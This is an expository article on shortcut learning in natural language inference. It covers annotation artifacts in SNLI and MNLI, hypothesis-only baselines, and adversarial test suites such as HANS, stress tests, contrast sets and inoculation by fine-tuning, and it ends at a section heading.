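# Diverse training data and adversarial test suites against shortcut learning in natural language inference

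## Natural language inference and the shortcuts models learn in it

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives two short texts, a premise (such as "Two dogs are running through a field") and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means that the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means that it may or may not be true.

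| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies after a stick, but the premise does not settle it. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The same dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

"Follows" has a looser meaning in natural language inference than in logic. A reader may use ordinary knowledge of the world, and has to assume that both sentences describe the same scene. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) shows why this assumption is needed, using one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if there was one boat, but are neutral if there may have been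 two.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, explained that NLI is appealing as a benchmark because succeeding at it requires a good grasp of what sentences mean but no other hard skill. A high score therefore seemed to measure language understanding, but it does so only if a model needs that understanding to get the score.

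### How crowdworkers wrote the data

Neural networks need many labelled examples, and few existed for NLI before 2015. The main hand-labelled sets, from the Recognizing Textual Entailment contests, held fewer than a thousand pairs each, and SICK, a larger set from 2014, had only 4,500 for training. Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 570,000 pairs, by hiring some 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions used the two dogs above as the example for all three. Because each caption received one hypothesis per label, the labels are almost equally common, and random guessing is right about a third of the time.

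Photo captions rarely deal with belief, time or possibility. To cover these topics, Williams and colleagues used nearly the same method to collect MultiNLI (MNLI), but took the premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 form a training set that covers five genres. Half of the test data comes from those five genres ("matched") and half from the other five ("mismatched").

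Both teams checked the labels. For about 57,000 SNLI pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. Agreement was equally high for MNLI. But the workers checked one pair at a time, which can't show whether the collection as a whole is skewed, even if every label is correct.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured which words go with which label and found an uneven distribution that reflected the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. For entailment, workers made the premise vaguer, replacing a dog with an animal, a beach with "outdoors", or an exact number with "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added an adjective or a purpose. For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the caption were asleep, since a sleeping person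 is not doing whatever the caption describes. Cats also turn up in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length differs by label too. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral one has nine.

Gururangan and colleagues called such regularities *annotation artifacts* and suspected that the instructions had caused some of them. The sample entailment in the instructions contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence ends in a purpose clause. Their explanation is a reasonable conjecture, but they did not test it by rerunning the task with other samples. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers build datasets, also attributes many such faults to task design and underspecified instructions.

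### Labels without premises

If a label depends on how two sentences relate, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the commonest label. Two teams ran this test in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and adjacent word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural sentence encoder on ten datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. On those two, both teams' hypothesis-only classifiers did far better than chance (for MNLI, the second team used the development set):

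| Data | Always the commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, matched | about 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | about 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The lower MNLI scores suggest that mixing genres weakens the cues but comes nowhere near removing them. On six of the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses.

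But careless writing is not always the reason a hypothesis-only classifier scores above chance. One of the ten datasets asks, among other things, whether a participant in an event was sentient, and there the classifier reached 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the most common label. It correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected that a campaign was. Poliak and colleagues treat this knowledge about the world as a different sort of bias. In another dataset the cue was apparently grammar, because the hypotheses that did not follow from their premises were often ungrammatical. Interpreting a hypothesis-only score therefore requires looking at the words in the hypotheses, and in SNLI they point strongly to careless writing. The team found that "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and that 88% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions.

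This evidence doesn't yet prove that a model that sees the premise uses the same cues. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an Easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92–93% on Easy SNLI and 69–73% on Hard SNLI. On matched MNLI, they scored 85–88% on the Easy part and 56–64% on the Hard part. The team concluded that the models leaned heavily on artifacts. That is probably right, but the models were also getting a good deal from the premise, since a model that reproduced the classifier's guesses would score zero on the Hard part. The Hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

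A later experiment, in *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), avoids this problem by pairing SNLI hypotheses with uninformative premises. It tested RoBERTa, an encoder model (a pretrained language model that outputs a label after fine-tuning, or further training, on a task). RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it fell below chance. It was therefore still answering from the hypothesis, mostly using the cues that the 2018 classifiers had picked up.

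Hypotheses written by language models also contain shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT, another encoder model, scored 72% on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets. The researchers checked 300 pairs per dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so poor labels do not explain the gap. The classifier scored higher because the machine-written hypotheses were more repetitive. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by saying that people were swimming, and the word "swimming" appears in about a third of its contradictions. Some giveaway words also came straight from the examples in the prompt, which supports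 the older suspicion about SNLI's instructions.

Researchers still use the hypothesis-only classifier as a routine check. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used it to compare a new dataset with SNLI and MNLI, and found that hypothesis-only models did well on the older two and poorly on the new one. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes a hypothesis-only version of ELECTRA, an encoder model.

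### Why ordinary training adopts a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, so shape and position predict the correct answer equally well. The network easily classifies new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than random guessing when the positions no longer match the shapes, because it learned to use position and ignore shape.

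Test data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution data) cannot expose such a rule, because the cue predicts the label there too. Exposing the rule requires out-of-distribution data, from a source where the cue does not reliably predict the label.

The way NLI models train makes this outcome likely. For each pair the model assigns a probability to each of the three labels, and the loss on that pair is

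loss = −log p(correct label).

Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. This loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so a model that relies on the word "nobody" can have the same loss as one that compares the two sentences.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined a shortcut that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect, because applying it requires both sentences. The shortcut is to predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. It correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses that made this shortcut useful to models, perhaps because the quickest way to write a true sentence is to delete words from the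 premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest.

In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on about 89% of the pairs it covers. A stricter version, which applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, is right on about 95%, with 1,274 pairs supporting it and 72 contradicting it.

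A model that assigns equal probability to all three labels has a loss of 1.10 per pair (with natural logarithms). If it learns to give entailment a probability of 0.89 whenever the words overlap completely, its average loss on those pairs drops to about 0.4. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 261 counterexamples, the pairs that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it predicts. Each counterexample has a loss above 2 and so pushes the model strongly away from the rule, but there are few of them.

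In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by keeping the overlap rule and adding a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction. The other 128 pairs, 0.03% of the training set, require a model to attend to who or what stands in which role. One example is the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

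These counts show only that models had an opportunity to learn the overlap rule. The rule covers 2,419 pairs, about 0.6% of MNLI's training data, too few to account for a model's overall MNLI score. A model could also get all 261 counterexamples wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy, and its score on an ordinary test set from the same source would barely change. To find out whether models had adopted the rule, McCoy and colleagues had to build a test for it, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

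When a shortcut and the intended rule both fit the data, there is also some reason to expect models to learn the shortcut. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Shah and colleagues (2020) attributed shortcut learning to a "simplicity bias", meaning that networks settle on the simplest function consistent with the training data. Checking whether the same words appear in both sentences is much simpler than working out who paid whom. More data of the same kind will not change that. Geirhos and colleagues point out that systematic biases persist in very large datasets, and another 400,000 pairs written to the same instructions would presumably contain the same proportion of counterexamples.

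### Testing for a shortcut and training it away

Researchers have responded in two ways. One is to build an *adversarial test suite*, a set of examples chosen or written so that a model relying on a given shortcut gets them wrong. The HANS suite can reveal that a model uses the overlap rule, but testing the model doesn't change it. HANS also detects only the shortcuts its builders thought of.

*Data diversification* changes the training set instead, by adding kinds of examples it lacks or by weakening the link between a cue and a label. The resulting model may be better even if its score on the old in-distribution test hardly changes. Careless changes can also do harm. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the Easy pairs, but saw that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" would make "no" a sign of entailment or neutral. Deletion would also remove examples that teach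 valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. They thought it better to balance a cue across the labels than to try to remove it.

Researchers combine the two responses when they write more examples like those in a test suite and train on them. McCoy and colleagues did this themselves with new sentences built on the patterns of HANS, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that does well on HANS after such training may no longer use the overlap rule, or it may have memorised how HANS sentences look. Further testing on HANS cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the model has to be tested on sentences built on other patterns.

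## How adversarial test suites are built and how models score on them

To expose a shortcut, a test set needs many examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but ordinary test sets contain few. Researchers have obtained more by generating new sentence pairs from templates, altering existing pairs by rule or by hand, and searching existing test sets for hard pairs. Each method exposes only some shortcuts.

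### New pairs from templates

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for three shortcuts, all of which lead a model to predict entailment. The *lexical overlap* shortcut is the overlap rule, and the *subsequence* shortcut is its stricter version for unbroken stretches of the premise. The *constituent* shortcut applies only if the stretch is a complete phrase or clause. The three are nested, so any pair that the constituent shortcut covers also falls under the other two. In the table, the premise comes before the arrow and the hypothesis after it.

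| Shortcut | Entailment is correct | Entailment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

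For each of the three shortcuts, the team wrote ten templates, five that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. One template for the subsequence shortcut has a noun, a preposition, a second noun and a verb in the premise, and only the second noun and the verb in the hypothesis. It yields pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The team kept the three groups from overlapping by ensuring that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken stretch of its premise, and that none in the subsequence group is a complete phrase or clause of its premise.

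Templates let McCoy and colleagues rule out some other explanations for a model's right or wrong answers. Given "The student read the book", a model could reject the hypothesis "The book read the student" simply because books don't read. They therefore chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so many sentences in HANS are about doctors, judges and actors. To test models fairly, they also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction that a template needs. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model that has only seen "believe" followed by a person as its object could not have learned why.

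HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in its examples. Given "The judge helped the actor", the sentence "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since both may be true, but most readers would infer that the actor didn't help, which makes it closer to a contradiction. For models with three labels, McCoy and colleagues took the most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead made little difference, since the models almost always gave more than half of the probability to one label.

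Half of the pairs are entailed, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50% overall, with 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the others. The two halves therefore need separate scores. In 2019 the team tested four models trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN follows the grammatical structure of the sentence, and BERT was pretrained on a large amount of other text before it was trained on MNLI.

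| Model | MNLI test set | Entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Not entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

These scores are close to what a model following the shortcuts would get. The difficulty of the sentences is unlikely to explain them, since random guessing would have scored 50% on the non-entailed pairs and three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

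BERT's 16% on lexical overlap is an average over very different results. It got none of the subject/object swaps right, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", and none of the non-entailed passives. On conjunctions it reached 39%, correctly rejecting some pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". Some of that 39% probably came from a general tendency to reject conjunctions, since BERT also wrongly rejected 23% of the entailed pairs with conjunctions. Results on conditionals were also uneven. BERT was right about half the time when the hypothesis was the clause after "if" or "unless", but always wrong when it was the main clause, as with "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" and "The doctors resigned".

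Later encoder models did better. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI five times each and averaged the results. With entailed and non-entailed pairs pooled, BERT scored 62.9% on the lexical overlap group, 52.1% on subsequence and 56.0% on constituent, not far from the scores it would get by always predicting entailment. RoBERTa scored 83.3%, 64.6% and 68.1%. The lexical overlap scores need some caution because BERT's accuracy on that group's non-entailed pairs can vary between 6% and 54% when only the random training seed changes.

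HANS is a good test of whether a model uses word overlap in place of sentence structure. It doesn't test whether a model relies on giveaway words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", because its hypotheses are plain statements about what one person did. Every word in a HANS hypothesis also appears in the premise, so HANS can't detect the reverse of the overlap shortcut, in which a model predicts neutral because the hypothesis contains words that the premise lacks.

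### Existing pairs altered by rule

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) identified that reverse shortcut by altering pairs from MNLI's development set. The team first sampled 100 pairs that a leading 2017 model had mislabelled and sorted them by apparent cause. High or low word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors, negation words for 13%, and antonyms, numbers, length and grammar for 3–5% each. The team then wrote programs to generate many pairs with these features and called the results *stress tests*.

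Three of the tests add to the premise or hypothesis a statement that is always true. Joining such a statement to a sentence with "and" does not affect whether the sentence is true, so the pair keeps its label, whether entailment, neutral or contradiction. A program can therefore alter every pair in the development set without anyone relabelling it. For example, one premise reads "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and its altered hypothesis reads "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The pair is still an entailment, but the hypothesis now contains "not", a word that MNLI's writers favoured in contradictions.

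The *word overlap* test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis instead, which makes the two sentences less alike without adding a negation. The *length mismatch* test adds the same phrase five times to the premise. These sentences are unnatural and might confuse people too, so Naik and colleagues gave pairs to three annotators. The annotators' label matched the original for 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs, which Naik and colleagues considered similar to the agreement on ordinary MNLI pairs.

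For the *antonym* test, a program replaces one word of a sentence with its opposite from WordNet, a database of relations between words. This turns "I love the Cinderella story" into "I hate the Cinderella story", which contradicts it. The *numerical reasoning* test uses sentences from algebra problems. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, it follows that he has less than 750 pounds. Swapping the premise and hypothesis makes the pair neutral. The *spelling* test misspells one word of the hypothesis, such as "teh" for "the".

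The table gives accuracy on the matched genres. The 2018 column shows the range for the four published models that Naik and colleagues tested. The 2020 scores come from Moosavi and colleagues, who ran only the three tests with added phrases.

| Test | Four models, 2018 | BERT, 2020 | RoBERTa, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, unaltered | 70–74% | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Word overlap | 47–58% | 59.5% | 65.5% |
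| Negation | 40–52% | 55.5% | 57.3% |
| Length mismatch | 48–64% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| Antonyms | 12–36% | – | – |
| Numerical reasoning | 21–30% | – | – |
| Spelling | 51–68% | – | – |

Naik and colleagues found that models wrongly labelled more pairs as neutral on the negation test than on the unaltered pairs. The expected increase in contradiction predictions did not occur. The word overlap test had the same effect. For the model that scored highest on it, wrong neutral answers grew from 33% of all errors on the unaltered pairs to 85%. The team explains that the added words lowered the overlap between the sentences and that this mattered more than the word "not". The negation test is therefore poorly named, and a low score on it is weak evidence that a model relies on negation words. Interpreting the score requires checking which wrong label the model chose.

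The 2020 results fit this explanation. BERT lost only 3 points when the extra phrases were in the premise, but 25 when a single one was in the hypothesis. A premise can contain any amount of material that the hypothesis doesn't mention, whereas new material in a hypothesis is usually a good reason to answer neutral. Trivially true material is an exception, which these models had apparently not learned.

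A model can learn to ignore one particular added phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple model on MNLI plus a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on the negation test, which uses the same phrase, rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its score on unaltered pairs. When they changed the phrase in the test to "green is not red", its accuracy was 49.0%. A good score on a test with a single fixed phrase may show only that the model was trained on that phrase.

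The antonym test mostly detects the overlap shortcut again. Its pairs share every word but one, and on average 86% of the models' errors were predictions of entailment. It is a useful addition to HANS because it uses natural sentences and breaks the overlap rule in a different way. But its labels are less reliable. When three people checked 100 pairs, at least two agreed that the pair was a contradiction in only 86 cases. Every pair in the test is labeled contradiction, so a model that always predicted contradiction would get a perfect score.

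Models did worse than random guessing on the examples involving numbers, and here too their most common mistake was predicting entailment for sentence pairs with similar wording. They also tended to label an entailed pair a contradiction if it contained "more than" or "less than". Naik and colleagues suspected that MNLI's workers had often used these phrases when writing contradictions.

Stress tests cover only what their designers noticed and could automate. Naik and colleagues started from a sample of errors but built no tests for the 12% that required world knowledge, the 6% that had no clear answer even for people, or the 26% that had no visible cause. Together, these make up 44% of the sample. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, lists later stress tests for other abilities, such as understanding definitions and combining word meanings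 correctly.

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) also uses a program to alter existing sentences, but changes their meaning on purpose. It takes premises from SNLI's training set and creates each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short phrase. "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", a contradiction under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gives an entailment, and replacing "wine" with "champagne" gives a neutral pair. Every new word also occurs in SNLI's training data, so unseen words alone cannot explain a model's errors.

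Automatic word replacement can produce nonsense. Replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" works in a sentence about countries but not in one about Michael Jordan. The team discarded hypotheses containing word pairs that are rare in Wikipedia, then had three crowdworkers check each remaining example. They estimated human accuracy at 94.1% on the new test set, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set.

Three models trained only on SNLI did far worse on Glockner and colleagues' test than on SNLI's own. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 51.9% for Decomposable Attention, from 87.9% to 65.6% for ESIM, and from 86.0% to 62.2% for a third model. KIM, which adds information from WordNet to ESIM, fell only from 88.6% to 83.5%. These totals are hard to interpret because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any of the four models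 did. Glockner and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and advised using their test only alongside SNLI's.

The results for separate groups of words are more informative. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonyms right, which looks like knowledge of synonyms until one sees its scores on contradictions, which ranged from 96.1% for colours to 21.0% for ordinal numbers and 3.3% for planets. Glockner and colleagues suspected that the models accepted synonyms because of the high word overlap. They then counted how often SNLI's training set has a contradiction with the original word in its premise and the replacement in its hypothesis:

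| Training contradictions with the same two words | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM had mostly learned which words exclude each other one pair at a time. This makes it harder to detect shortcuts with the test, because a wrong answer doesn't reveal its cause. A model may label Mars and Venus as entailment because it relies on overlap, or because nothing in its training data separated the two planets. Supplying the missing knowledge does not always help. KIM had access to WordNet, which alone is enough to label all the planet pairs correctly, but it got only 5% of them right.

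The test also measures only knowledge of word meaning, because at most one word or short phrase changes. A model that handled every synonym and antonym correctly but ignored word order could score very well on it and still get every subject/object swap in HANS wrong.

### Expert edits around existing test items

A program can replace a word with its opposite, but the many other small edits that change a label are hard to automate, because making them reliably generally requires being able to do the task already. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed that a dataset's creators make small edits to some of its test items by hand. The edited versions of one item, which usually have a different correct label from the original, form a *contrast set*.

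Their ten datasets don't include SNLI or MNLI, but the method is easy to apply to NLI. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". An expert could change "a field" to "a barn", which turns the entailment into a contradiction. The hypothesis is unchanged and still contains "animals" and "outdoors", both of which suggest entailment in SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier must give both versions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

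PERSPECTRUM is the closest of the ten datasets to NLI. In it, a model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. For example, the statement that school uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to remove opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. After an expert changed "worn" to "banned" in the claim, the same statement supported it.

Gardner and colleagues measure accuracy on the edited items and also *consistency*:

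consistency = number of sets in which the model gets every item right ÷ number of sets,

where the original item counts as part of its set. A model that ignores the edits can still be right about half of the items in two-item sets with opposite labels, but its consistency is zero.

On PERSPECTRUM, RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the original items, 85.7% on the edited ones and 78.8% on consistency. If its mistakes on the two versions had been unrelated, its expected consistency would be about 77% (0.903 × 0.857), so RoBERTa shows no sign of giving fixed answers here. Another test required a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, to decide whether a phrase such as "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks". The parser scored 64.7% on the original phrases and 46.0% on the edited ones. Its consistency was 17.3%, compared with the roughly 30% expected if its mistakes had been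 unrelated. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser usually gave the same answer for a given verb and noun, regardless of the phrase.

Accuracy fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM and up to 25.7 points on DROP, a reading test with arithmetic. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers tested one another on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. On PERSPECTRUM they got 90.3% of the edited items right, less than 5 points above RoBERTa.

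For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items would take 17 to 50 hours. That is much longer than generating items from a template but far shorter than building a dataset, and Gardner and colleagues argued that dataset authors should make these edits before release. They also advised against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the items would then reflect that model's weaknesses. *Adversarial NLI* instead had people write examples to fool a current model.

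Contrast sets can expose shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance. If a cue survives the edit and the label changes, a model relying on the cue will fail. But contrast sets miss a shortcut when the edit adds a cue that the model associates with the new label. If experts usually turn an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", for example, a model that associates "not" with contradiction will get the edited item right for the wrong reason. Editing only the premise avoids this particular problem. Because contrast sets stay close to the original test items, they also mostly lack constructions that are absent from the dataset. And since experts can write only a few of the possible edits, Gardner and colleagues warn that a high score cannot confirm that a model has learned the task, which is also true of every other test suite.

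### Hard items already in the test set

When test sentences are written or edited, models may fail because the new text is odd. Selecting items from an existing test set avoids this risk because it keeps the original sentences and labels. Gururangan and colleagues did this when they separated the pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. *HypoNLI* (2020) instead uses a list of word patterns that go with particular labels. A pair counts as easy if all the patterns in its hypothesis point to the correct label and as hard if all of them point to a wrong one. Pairs with conflicting patterns belong to neither group. A model without this bias should score about the same on the easy and hard pairs. For SNLI, the two groups contain 327 and 1,760 pairs, so the method leaves out about four-fifths of the test set.

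Both methods find only cues in the hypothesis. A more general way is to let a model's own learning indicate which items are hard. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) does this with *training dynamics*, a record of how a model's predictions on each item change during training. Suppose training passes over the data *E* times, and that after pass *e* the model gives the correct label of an item the probability *p*ₑ. Two numbers then summarise the item:

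confidence = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_E) / *E*

variability = the standard deviation of *p*₁, …, *p*_E.

If the probabilities of an item's correct label over three passes are 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99, its confidence is 0.95 and it is easy. If they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, its confidence is 0.15, and a wrong label had a higher probability in every pass. An SNLI pair such as "A man is asleep on a bench" and "A man is sleeping" could have low confidence like this, because a model that has linked "sleeping" with contradiction will tend to give the correct label a low probability. The calculation can take fairly little compute. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the variability of items after a shortened training run correlated highly with their variability after a full one.

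Cosma and colleagues (2024) extended this method to pick out the hard items in existing NLI test sets. This selection requires no list of shortcuts and no new sentences. It can in principle find a cue in the hypothesis, in the premise or in the relation between the two, as long as the model learned the cue and some test items contradict it.

The drawback is that low confidence has several possible causes. Naik and colleagues examined an MNLI error in which the premise mentions a statue of John Knox with a Bible in his hand and the hypothesis states that Knox read the Bible. The official label is entailment, the model answered neutral, and Naik and colleagues classed the pair as ambiguous. Such an item is hard because its label is debatable, and a model that disagrees with the label may have understood both sentences. Hard items may also require knowledge that the model lacks. A low score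 on a test made of hard items therefore doesn't identify which shortcut, if any, is responsible.

Selecting test pairs from a dataset also can't supply examples it lacks. In MNLI's training set, counterexamples to the overlap rule with no negation to give them away are so rare that, at the same rate, a test set of 10,000 pairs would have about three. This may be why BERT's scores differ so much between suites. On the Hard part of MNLI, Moosavi and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy at 75.3%, well above the 56–64% of the models from 2018 and only 9 points below its score on ordinary MNLI data. The same BERT models scored 52.1% on the subsequence pairs in HANS, about 2 points more than they would have got by answering "entailment" every time.

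## What a failed test suite shows about the model and its training data

BERT scored 4% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs in HANS, but the score alone doesn't show why it failed. A model may fail a test suite because it can't learn the kind of inference being tested, because its training data gave it too little chance to learn it, or because the suite itself is flawed. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and more than one may apply.

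### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. They give a trained model a small dose of the examples it fails on, and then check whether it has adapted:

1. Train the model on the original dataset, such as MNLI. Measure its accuracy on that dataset's own test data and on the suite. The difference between the two is the *performance gap*.
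2. Set aside some of the suite's examples for training (at most 1,000 in their experiments) and keep the rest for testing.
3. Continue training the same model on the examples set aside. Stop when its accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes.
4. Measure accuracy again on the original test data and on the rest of the suite.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The gap closes and accuracy on the original data holds. | The original training data lacked variety. The model could learn the suite's examples once it saw some. |
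| Neither accuracy changes. | The model has a weakness that a little more data does not repair. |
| Accuracy on the original data falls, whatever happens on the suite. | The suite conflicts with the original data, perhaps because it has a different mix of labels or artifacts of its own. |

Liu and colleagues tried this on five of the stress tests, using ESIM and Decomposable Attention trained on MNLI. The word overlap and negation tests gave the first result in the table. After 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, ESIM had closed over 90% of the gap on both tests and was still accurate on MNLI. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the failures to MNLI, which has few hypotheses that end with an irrelevant true statement.

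However, each of these two tests ends every example with the same phrase, so a model can close the gap by learning to ignore that phrase, as Naik and colleagues' retrained model apparently did. Inoculation shows that a model can adapt to the test, but not how much it has learned by adapting.

On the spelling and length mismatch tests, extra training hardly helped either model and did not harm accuracy on MNLI. A version of ESIM that also processed individual letters did no better on misspelled words, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect a weakness beyond the way ESIM represents words. For length mismatch, the evidence against ESIM is weak because its gap was only 2.5 points before the extra training. Training on 1,000 examples also can't show that a model would fail to learn from 10,000.

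The numerical reasoning test gave the third result. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples and Decomposable Attention after 750, but both became substantially less accurate on MNLI. It is hard to believe that a network learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, so Liu and colleagues looked for an easier way to pass. They found three rules, applied in order, that depend only on where the phrases "more than" and "less than" appear:

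| Position of "more than" or "less than" | Answer | Pairs covered | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | Contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | Neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only in the premise | Entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |

Together the rules get 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs right, or 82%, without using any numbers. (In the example about Tim's cement, the phrase is in the hypothesis of an entailed pair, so the published rules may have swapped the two positions, though that would not affect the score.) The suite was built to expose shortcuts, but it also contained one. Models trained only on MNLI could not benefit from it because they had never seen the suite's pattern of labels, but any model trained on a sample of the suite could.

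Inoculation is also uninformative when nearly all of a suite's examples have the same label. A model trained on a few pairs from the antonym test, for example, would learn to answer "contradiction" every time and would then do badly on MNLI.

### Testing what the model learned from the extra examples

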